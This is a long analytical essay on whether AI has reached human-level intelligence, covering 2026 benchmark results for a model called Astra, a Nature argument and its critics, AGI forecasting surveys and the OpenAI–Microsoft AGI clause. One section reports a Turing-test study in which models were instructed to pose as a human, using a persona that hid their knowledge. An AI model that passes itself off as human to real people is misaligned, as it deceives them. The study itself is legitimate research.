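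Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that machines would still need many more actions than people even after they began to finish the games. This remains true of programs that try every possibility. But the best models tend either to fail to work out a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person once they have worked it out. An important supposed difference between human and machine learning disappeared within six months, at least for games of this kind.

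Part of Astra's lead may come from how ARC Prize ran the comparison. People got no bonus for using fewer moves and had at most 30 minutes per game, while Astra could reason before every move without lowering its score. But this can't explain all of the lead, because earlier models had the same advantage and scored below 1 per cent.

ARC Prize nevertheless says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its definition of AGI requires human learning efficiency for every skill that people can acquire, and Astra's result covers only one type of task. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, while ARC Prize stresses that the real world is more complex and open-ended. It had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it has not changed its standard to exclude Astra. But when ARC Prize released the human data, it wrote "We do not yet have AGI.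 This dataset is the receipt." The data may have supported that claim in the spring, when machines were far behind people, but they no longer do.

Training on similar games is another possible explanation for the high scores. Keeping the games private stops a model from memorising the solutions, but its developers could still train it on thousands of games like them, as ARC Prize suspects happened with the puzzles. Results from DiG-bench, a test from August 2026, make this less worrying. Its text games show players short strings of letters and symbols, and players have to discover the rules. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort with a basic harness. Training on coloured grids would probably not be enough to achieve that.

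### What the games measure

The same model can score very differently with different tools. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which a model writes the rules of a game as a computer program. The harness checks the program against every move so far, and the model can use the program to search for a plan before acting. On the public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 per cent with its ordinary programming tools and 99.2 per cent with this harness. When the researchers made Opus 4.8 describe the rules in prose instead of code, its score on the ten hardest games fell from 72.9 to 58.8 per cent.

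Zeng and colleagues conclude that the best models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that understanding. The games were public, so the exact scores call for some caution, but the comparisons within each model are informative. Astra did something similar without the extra tools. In its notes on one game, it invented a shorthand for the lengths of the moving parts and the order in which to change them.

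In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that the main difficulty is perception, because people see a picture while the official test gives models a list of 4,096 numbers. On the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when given the numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 when given an image. This was a single trial on an easy level. When Banwait added a written description of the objects and their layout to his own system, its efficiency on the public games rose only from 59.4 to 63.5 per cent. ARC Prize had already rejected this explanation for the best models, because a handcrafted strategy let one of them solve a game from the numbers alone. The format probably lowered the early scores without being the main reason they were low, so in Firestone's terms some of the failure reflected performance rather than competence.

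Kim and Kim raise a different doubt, that counting actions doesn't show what a player has learned. An efficient machine may have worked out the same rules as a person, or different rules that happen to work on that level. The ka59 example shows that the second can happen, though wrong rules are less likely to keep working across six or more levels. Changing a rule partway through a game, much as Kim and Kim suggest doing with puzzles, would help distinguish the two cases.

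## Whether AI has already reached human level

ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, but others had been saying since 2023 that AGI already existed. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued this in a 2023 essay about the language models of the time. According to Musser, they made the claim because the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world as well as of grammar. A model that can complete "She left the ice cream in the sun, so it" must have learned something about heat. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader range of abilities.

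People who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music, which suggests that language and reasoning are at least partly separate in humans. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation, so the range of things we can ask them to do is open-ended. He may be right, but his argument concerns only how many kinds of task a system can attempt. Morris and colleagues based their low grade for the chatbots of 2023 on how well the chatbots did those tasks.

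### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, four academics at the University of California San Diego made a stronger claim in the journal *Nature*. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Their argument has six steps:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability. People are the standard example of it, and a pocket calculator lacks it.
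2. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human way of thinking, or superintelligence.
3. We infer that other people have it from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. The best language models behave in ways that would be more than enough evidence in a person.
5. General intelligence explains this behaviour better than the alternatives do.
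6. The best language models therefore have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues start from an informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", which the philosopher Edward Feser quotes in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026). By breadth they mean ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth they mean doing well in them. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that they consider any exact threshold "inevitably arbitrary". Chen and colleagues also assume that people have general intelligence and set aside LeCun's view that nobody does.

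The second step is the easiest to accept. No person knows everything, so a standard that requires a machine to know everything would exclude humans too. Chen thinks people who demand this confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

For the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, roughly what it takes to pass a Turing test. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

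We do demand more evidence from a machine than from a person, but we have a good reason. As Davis pointed out about exams, a person who can pass a hard test nearly always has the simpler abilities too. We know much less about which abilities go together in a machine, so the extra demand need not be a bias. Chen and colleagues could fairly reply that they do have more evidence, because researchers have tested language models on a far wider range of tasks than any person ever attempts, though doubt remains about the tasks nobody has tried.

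### GPT-4.5 in the Turing test

The best evidence for the lowest tier comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), which reports an experiment with 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person.

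The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of a shy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, and usually answers in fewer than five words. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
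| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Interrogators would take a perfect imitation for the human 50 per cent of the time, because they would have to guess. They took GPT-4.5 with the persona for the human 73 per cent of the time, so they had noticed a difference between it and the people but misread it. Without the persona, they were right in 64 per cent of its games, which still fulfils Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time.

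Machines had improved quickly at the Turing test. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports an earlier online version, in which the best GPT-4 set-up passed in 49.7 per cent of games and people passed in 66 per cent.

The result is weak evidence of general intelligence, though. The 2025 conversations had a median length of eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona that didn't show wide knowledge, so it passed the first tier partly by hiding what would help it reach the second. Jones and Bergen describe the test as one of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence. They doubt that simple tricks could explain the whole result, because the machine had to seem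 more human than a real person in each game. But if interrogators judge mainly by style, a machine could do that just by having a more convincing style.

### Testing the answers to objections

Chen and colleagues answer ten objections in their article. One is that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

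That is true of chess, but if both masters switched to a new game, the fast learner would probably be better at it for years, and learning new games is one of the cognitive tasks that people can do. The reply also leaves out the difference between a model's training and what it can learn afterwards. A model might need a library to learn English and then only a few examples to learn a new task. That would be a better reply, but the evidence for it was poor in February. When ARC-AGI-3 launched a month later, the best model scored 0.5%. Astra's scores in September supplied much of the missing evidence, at least for small games.

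Other critics care about efficiency for its own sake. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would reason much better. That is a reasonable ambition, but such a system would be better than people, so Chen and colleagues can reject it as a test of human level. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* suggested allowing the machine only as much energy and space as a person uses. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, we are firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and claiming to have achieved flight. But the main reason not to call this flight is that the projectile can't turn, hover or land. If it could do all that, we would probably say it was flying, regardless of how much energy it used.

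Another objection is that language models don't set their own goals. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Such an oracle would certainly seem intelligent. Will Conner, commenting on Daily Nous, wanted a much fuller answer to the objection, because general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals in new situations.

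The oracle example shows that a system can be intelligent without acting on its own, but not that such a system can do almost everything people can do with their minds. A doctor might answer every question correctly but never notice, unless someone asks, that the patient has turned blue. Noticing what needs doing is a cognitive task, so by their own definition a machine that can't do it has a gap. Whether the gap is large enough to matter depends on how we read "almost all".

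They point out that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not make him less intelligent. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence requires movement, but a poor one to someone who thinks a body is necessary for learning about the world in the first place, because Hawking grew up with an able body. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics include things humans do with their bodies. Excluding movement is a defensible way to define intelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues do it too, but it does not show that critics who include movement are biased.

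Their answer on "hallucination", the confident false statements that language models sometimes make, is that people also have false memories and assert them confidently. But the important questions are how often a system makes such errors and whether anyone can predict them. Another commenter observed that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of her answers are shaky. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of the same news sources and often reached the same verdicts. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models usually gave a confident answer anyway. A model like that could be as accurate as an expert and still be harder to rely on.

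### Whether the inside matters

The third step, judging machines by behaviour as we judge people, drew the most criticism. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objected that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as two comparable black boxes. He argues that we have to call the human mind intelligent because we don't fully understand how it produces behaviour, whereas we know how language models work because engineers designed them to predict tokens. In his view, that mechanism explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He thinks AGI is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require behaviour that the known mechanism alone can't fully explain.

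No machine seems able to meet this standard, since engineers who understood their machine completely could always account for what it did. The standard would also imply that nobody had ever been intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the activity of neurons. We would instead say that they had found out how intelligence works in people.

Vannacci may also overstate how much the mechanism explains. Knowing that a model predicts tokens doesn't explain why it can solve one geometry problem and not another. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

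The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the objection in the comments on Daily Nous. He wrote that a large enough look-up table could in principle give suitable answers to anything anyone typed, but nobody would call the table intelligent, so intelligence can't be behaviour alone. He agrees that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, but we also know that they have brains like ours. He compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes.

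The lookup table refutes a definition of intelligence as behaviour, but it is less useful against an inference to the best explanation, because nobody could build it. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, about as many as the atoms in the observable universe. Even if only one string in a trillion were a sensible question, the table would need 10^68 entries. A language model is far smaller than that, so it can't be looking up every answer and must have some way of handling new questions. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, and that language models only show that an unintelligent system can be smaller than people thought. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

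His comparison with fruit is more convincing. It implies that the rival explanations for good behaviour differ between people and machines. In February 2026, a serious rival explanation for language models was that they had a huge collection of trained skills but little ability to learn new ones, like the office system described earlier. That explanation predicts success on familiar kinds of task and failure on unfamiliar ones. It fits the ARC-AGI-3 scores from March quite well, but fits the September scores badly. So the fifth step of the *Nature* argument was probably premature when it appeared, but looks considerably stronger now.

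Feser thinks that weighing explanations is the wrong approach. He compares AI to stage magic. However convincing a conjuror's act becomes, we know it isn't real magic because sleight of hand can only produce an imitation. We know this from the kind of method the conjuror uses, not from comparing hypotheses. He argues that computers likewise respond only to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so better programs only produce better imitations. He takes this distinction between "syntax" and "semantics" from Searle, whose Chinese room was meant to establish it.

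The comparison with a conjuror fails in one respect, because a conjuror only appears to saw a woman in half, while a program that proves a theorem produces a proof that anyone can check. If proving theorems is an intelligent activity, the program has done more than appear intelligent. Feser would answer that the proof means something only to the people who read it. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason from one proposition to another, and he thinks a machine does none of these.

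Feser also objects that the definition in *Nature* is circular, since "cognitive" tasks may just mean tasks that require intelligence, and too broad, since a mere imitation of intelligence could meet it. Chen and colleagues could answer the first objection by listing the tasks, but they can't answer the second to his satisfaction. They hold that intelligence is "a functional property that can be realized in different substrates", so for them a system that does everything intelligence does is intelligent. An anonymous reader asked under the post whether there was any specific behaviour that computers would never manage. Feser's argument doesn't require one, because it could be sound even if machines did every job people do.

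### Whether benchmarks show generality

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that high scores on known tests, which developers can prepare for, don't establish AGI, a term that originally meant flexible competence in a wide range of situations, including new ones. In some medical studies, they report, models kept answering accurately when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. Models that can answer correctly without key information, such as an X-ray, have probably learned patterns in the test rather than how to diagnose patients.

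They also draw on psychology experiments in which researchers trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but few of us would conclude that pigeons can reason about people. Something that behaves as we do on one task may be using a quite different method, which can fail on the next task.

Their economic evidence is less persuasive. They cite an estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns. These figures depend on how quickly firms adopt the technology and reorganise their work, as well as on what it can do, so they could be low even if the technology were very capable.

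They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the definition of AGI. This is only partly fair. The definition in *Nature* is very close to the one Morris and colleagues attribute to Legg and Goertzel. But Shanahan's definition concerns what a machine can learn, and by that standard Chen and colleagues asked for less.

This criticism predates Astra, and its claim that models are brittle when faced with novelty was more convincing then. Its other claims, that models lack lasting goals and depend on people to set and check their work, are harder to rebut with a game score.

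### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the news conference that people would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model". On social media, he said the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes, however, that the launch materials make no formal claim of AGI.

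Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and promised 400,000 more of the processors that AI runs on. Nvidia sells these processors, so Huang had an obvious interest in the announcement. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day.

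Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI had been achieved. According to Fortune (2026), Fridman's proposed measure was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. This is a strange test of human-level ability, because hardly any human could pass it, while a program might pass with one popular app and a lot of luck. TechSpot reports that Huang later said on an earnings call that AGI was a senseless milestone and had already arrived for certain tasks, but AGI for certain tasks is hard to distinguish from narrow AI.

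The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, examined both men's claims a few days later. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It therefore compared what was known about Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years, though only some of the evidence comes from Astra itself.

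| Test or achievement | Evidence for Astra |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar games) | Measured by ARC Prize: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very difficult mathematics) | Reported by OpenAI: 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | Reported by OpenAI: 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (office tasks) | Reported by OpenAI: 59.3% |
| AutomationBench (workflows with many steps) | Reported by OpenAI: 41.4% |
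| Turing's imitation game | Inferred from earlier GPT models |
| Lovelace Test (creating things its designers can't account for) | Inferred from earlier GPT models |
| Proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | Came from a different OpenAI model; Astra formalised and checked it |

Passing for human in the imitation game seems to depend heavily on style and instructions. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program more than half a century older, and GPT-4.5 needed a persona to succeed. It is therefore risky to infer from earlier models' results that Astra would do at least as well, even if it is more capable.

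The Lovelace Test has a different weakness. Its result depends on what "account for" means. If naming the mechanism is enough, as Vannacci thinks, no language model can pass. If designers have to explain in detail how the system arrived at its work, a language model might pass with nearly any interesting poem, because nobody can give such an explanation.

The last row concerns a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several. A commenter on Leiter Reports went further and asked what "it" refers to when we ask whether it is intelligent, since the boundary between models is largely a matter of branding. We can usually answer by naming a specific model and harness, as ARC Prize does. Brockman's phrase "this model, the last one, or the next one" does not identify a specific system that anyone could test.

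Astra also has no direct results on several other abilities that researchers have proposed as signs of AGI. Some of the older tests, such as the coffee test and the robot college student test, would be awkward to run because they need a robot.

OpenAI's charter supplies a definition that Brockman could have used, which is outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but the office results don't establish that Astra meets it. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, so it failed more than half of the benchmark, but we would need to know how office workers do on the same tasks to compare them with Astra.

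Marcus told the press that Huang's announcement felt like "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He prefers a list of ten very different tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage. Success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality, and by his count, Astra succeeds at one or two. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Australian Computer Society that there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in the name.

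### Why better machines brought more disagreement

The argument has grown as the evidence has accumulated, and people commonly explain this by saying that critics keep moving the standard. There is some truth in that. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, people for decades regarded passing the Turing test as nearly impossible and a strong indicator of AGI. By 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues were citing the test as an example of an easily gamed benchmark, though the system they named was Eugene Goostman, an older chatbot. Musser describes the same pattern after computers won at chess and Go.

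But to show that someone has moved a standard, we have to find the same person asking for more than before. Searle rejected the Turing test in 1980, when no machine was close to passing it. Before anyone did well on its games, ARC Prize said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Changing one's mind about a test can also be reasonable. People once thought that playing chess at the highest level would require general intelligence, but Deep Blue did it without any, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a bad test.

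Standards for AGI have also fallen. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the business consultancy Forrester, describes a first stage called "competent AGI", which works within a specific domain under close supervision. AGI in Legg's sense would have to work in nearly every domain.

A second explanation is that the term was always vague, but the vagueness matters only now that machines are close. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared this to driving to the Bay Area. People coming from New York can agree for days that they aren't there yet without knowing exactly where the Bay Area begins, but they will start arguing around Sacramento. This explanation accounts very well for when the disagreement arose. It also fits Chen and colleagues' point that there is no exact threshold, since reasonable people can disagree about how many gaps "almost all" allows.

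Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because then a little more progress in AI would settle the dispute. Feser would not change his mind however much the machines improved, while Agüera y Arcas thinks they reached human level several years ago, when they were barely articulate. They disagree about what "human level" means, rather than about exactly where its boundary lies.

The third explanation, that people use different definitions, therefore accounts best for who disagrees with whom. It also helps explain the timing. A 1997 chess program had no apparent mind, couldn't do most human work and couldn't learn a new game, so it failed every definition and nobody needed to say which one they meant. Language models improved at some of these things much sooner than at others, so the answer began to depend on the definition. Vagueness explains much of the remaining disagreement, which is between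 people who use the same definition.

The table sorts the main disputants by the sense they mostly rely on.

| Disputant | Is AI at human level? | Main sense of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, by 2023 | Abilities, counting breadth more than quality |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes, by February 2026 | Abilities, both broad and deep |
| Huang | Yes | Abilities in March (building a company); unstated in September |
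| Brockman | Yes, or very nearly | Unstated; abilities, if he meant OpenAI's charter |
| Feser | No | Having a mind |
| Vannacci | Not established | Having a mind, in the form of understanding |
| Maudlin | No | Having a mind, judged partly by how it works |
| ARC Prize | Makes no such claim | Learning |
| Bach | No | Learning, with far less data than people need |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | No | Learning and flexibility, with doubts about how the models work |

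*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The switch makes them easier to misread. The longer phrase is now associated with superintelligence and consciousness, so readers may think they are claiming much more than their evidence addresses.

Marcus is the hardest of these people to place. His ten tasks test what a machine can do, and he and Brundage would accept eight successes as strong evidence. But in his article with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, he uses the pigeons to argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a machine has the abilities that matter. If a machine completed all ten tasks by a process quite unlike human thought, its success would count strongly in its favour, but Marcus would still have a reason to doubt it.

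## How the labels shape forecasts, contracts and policy

Two people can agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. That disagreement matters a good deal to someone who has to forecast when AGI will arrive, or who has promised to pay a business partner until it does. The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from surveys in which AI researchers gave very different dates in answer to questions that mean nearly the same thing.

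### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another was about "full automation of labour", the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt, and to ignore jobs in which being human is an advantage, such as jury member.

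The combined forecasts gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2047 and full automation a 50 per cent chance by 2116. The 69-year gap is almost three times as long as the expected wait for HLMI. The two dates should be the same, or nearly so, because a machine that can do every task in a dentist's day, from drilling teeth to calming a frightened child, can presumably do the dentist's job.

The gap already appeared in the survey's first round. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that round, put HLMI about 45 years away and full automation 122 years away. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether respondents really expected people to have machines that do everything better and then "effectively sit on that for several generations". Slow adoption can't explain the gap unless respondents ignored the instruction to think only about feasibility.

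Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point to two differences in how they asked the two questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so people answering the other question may have allowed for wars and other disasters. And before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

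The sequence of occupations is probably the more important difference, since disasters could explain a gap of 69 years only if respondents thought them quite likely. Someone who has just thought of a hard case, such as a nursery teacher, is likely to base their date for full automation on that case. "Every task" includes the hard cases too, but respondents can give a date for it without picturing any. The HLMI date may be too early because respondents forgot the hardest tasks, or the automation date may be too late because they dwelt on them.

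The form of the question changed the answer even when the definition was fixed. Half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, and their 50 per cent point was 17 years away. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years, and their 50 per cent point was 34 years away.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for HLMI moved earlier, to 2042, and so did the date for full automation, to 2098, 56 years later. AI Impacts sent invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses and analyzed answers from 1,580 people. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it recruited from.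 The answers also predate Astra by 21 months.

Most readers see only the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people report the HLMI figures far more widely than those for full automation. He combined the answers to both questions into one forecast.

The meaning of HLMI has also varied. Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) builds on their survey and keeps their definition. AI Impacts sets a much higher bar, asking about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review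 of the field, reports AI Impacts' results with the older definition. Its readers could easily conclude that experts expect machines to match a typical worker by 2047, when that forecast was for machines that meet AI Impacts' higher bar.

### Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute

Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, has two long-running questions about AGI. The first is when a single system will be "weakly general". The system has to pass a Turing test, do well on a test of common-sense language and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn to explore the game Montezuma's Revenge in less than 100 hours of play. The second is about the "first general AI system", which has to pass a two-hour Turing test, score highly on a broad exam and on programming problems, and assemble a model car from a kit. On 26 July 2026 the forecasts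 were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one.

These requirements are specific enough for strangers to bet on, but the question resolves only when somebody demonstrates one system that meets all of them. No company has much reason to test its best model on a decade-old video game, so the August 2028 date may partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to run the tests.

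The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher standard, requiring AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI would arrive by then, the median expert put the date at 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, was 2047.

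Asking forecasters how a panel will judge a vague event helps to settle whether it has happened, but their forecasts are easy to misreport. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a scenario of "rapid" progress. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a 23 per cent probability of rapid progress, then corrected its report after a critic objected. The two differ because a forecaster could be certain that exactly 23 panelists in 100 will choose the rapid scenario, and so give almost no chance to a majority choosing it.

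The loosest recent definition produced the earliest estimates of arrival. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent said that such a system already existed, and another 24.3 per cent expected one within two years. This was a small online poll, so it is weak evidence of what researchers in general think.

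| What has to exist | Who answered, and when | Typical date |
|---|---|---|
| A wide range of intellectual tasks, at a well-trained person's level | 103 researchers, October 2026 | Within about five years |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2028 |
| "First general AI system" | Metaculus users, July 2026 | 2032 |
| HLMI (every task) | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Better than the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | Superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047 |
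| The same | Experts, spring 2026 | 2050 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

We can't attribute the whole spread to wording, because different people answered at different times. Two comparisons reduce this problem. The two Metaculus dates come from much the same crowd on the same day, and wording seems to account for about four years of difference between them. The two AI Impacts dates come from the same survey, and wording seems to account for most of the 56 years between them.

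### Disagreement about progress itself

When forecasters all answer a question with the same wording, any remaining spread in their answers is a better guide to real disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 survey that asked experts whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. A quarter of them thought it 81 per cent likely and another quarter only 30 per cent. The question doesn't depend on a definition of AGI. An OpenAI model has since proposed a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes. If the solution is correct, the more confident group was closer.

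Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar pattern when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers largely agreed that AI agents would get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI research, but not on how soon or on what would follow. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. People at the companies may know more about what is coming, or may have a stronger motive to believe in it, but we can't tell which from 25 interviews.

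Changes in the forecasts over time can also be hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date in the AI Impacts surveys moved 13 years earlier. The same surveys asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and those dates moved only one year earlier on average. Part of the difference is that respondents expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left little room for a large change. ChatGPT may also have changed how researchers felt about "every task" more than it changed their views on any particular task.

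### Predictions from 1965 and 1970

Forecasts of human-level AI are much older than these surveys. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work a man can do". In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", one that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him.

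Simon's prediction is close to full automation of labour, except that it doesn't require the machines to be cheaper than people. Fulfilling it would have required showing by 1985 that a machine could do any job, including roofing and nursing. The forecast attributed to Minsky compares one machine with an average person and gives five examples. That machine would have needed hands, but it wouldn't have had to perform surgery.

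Both predictions were wrong under any definition we might choose, because no machine of 1978 or 1985 could hold a sensible conversation or do a day's work in a garage. Even a vague forecast can be clearly wrong when machines fall far short of it.

The wording would matter more if someone made the same predictions today. Language models can discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, and they could probably handle office politics by email. Someone who treats greasing a car as a colourful detail might say that the machine described in *Life* now exists. Simon's prediction still wouldn't have come true, because it covers "any work" and machines can't do most skilled manual jobs.

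### The AGI clause

For several years, a contract worth billions of dollars depended on the definition of AGI. In 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under the arrangement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

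The only public definition was in OpenAI's charter, which did not explain what counted as "most" economically valuable work. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by claiming success early, and Microsoft by disputing the claim. Bostrom told TRT World that, for practical purposes, AGI might be the level of intelligence "at which OpenAI chooses to cut its contractual obligations with Microsoft".

In December 2024 The Information reported that under a private 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

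This definition is an absurd measure of intelligence, because a very profitable advertising system might meet it, while a machine that could do everything people do might not if the law kept it off the market. It makes sense as a contract term, because Microsoft could not lose access before the technology was able to generate the returns investors were owed. Microsoft hoped for returns on that scale. Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion, on investments that have since come to about $13 billion. But the definition required only the ability to generate the profits, so lawyers could still have argued over whether a system that had not yet generated them qualified.

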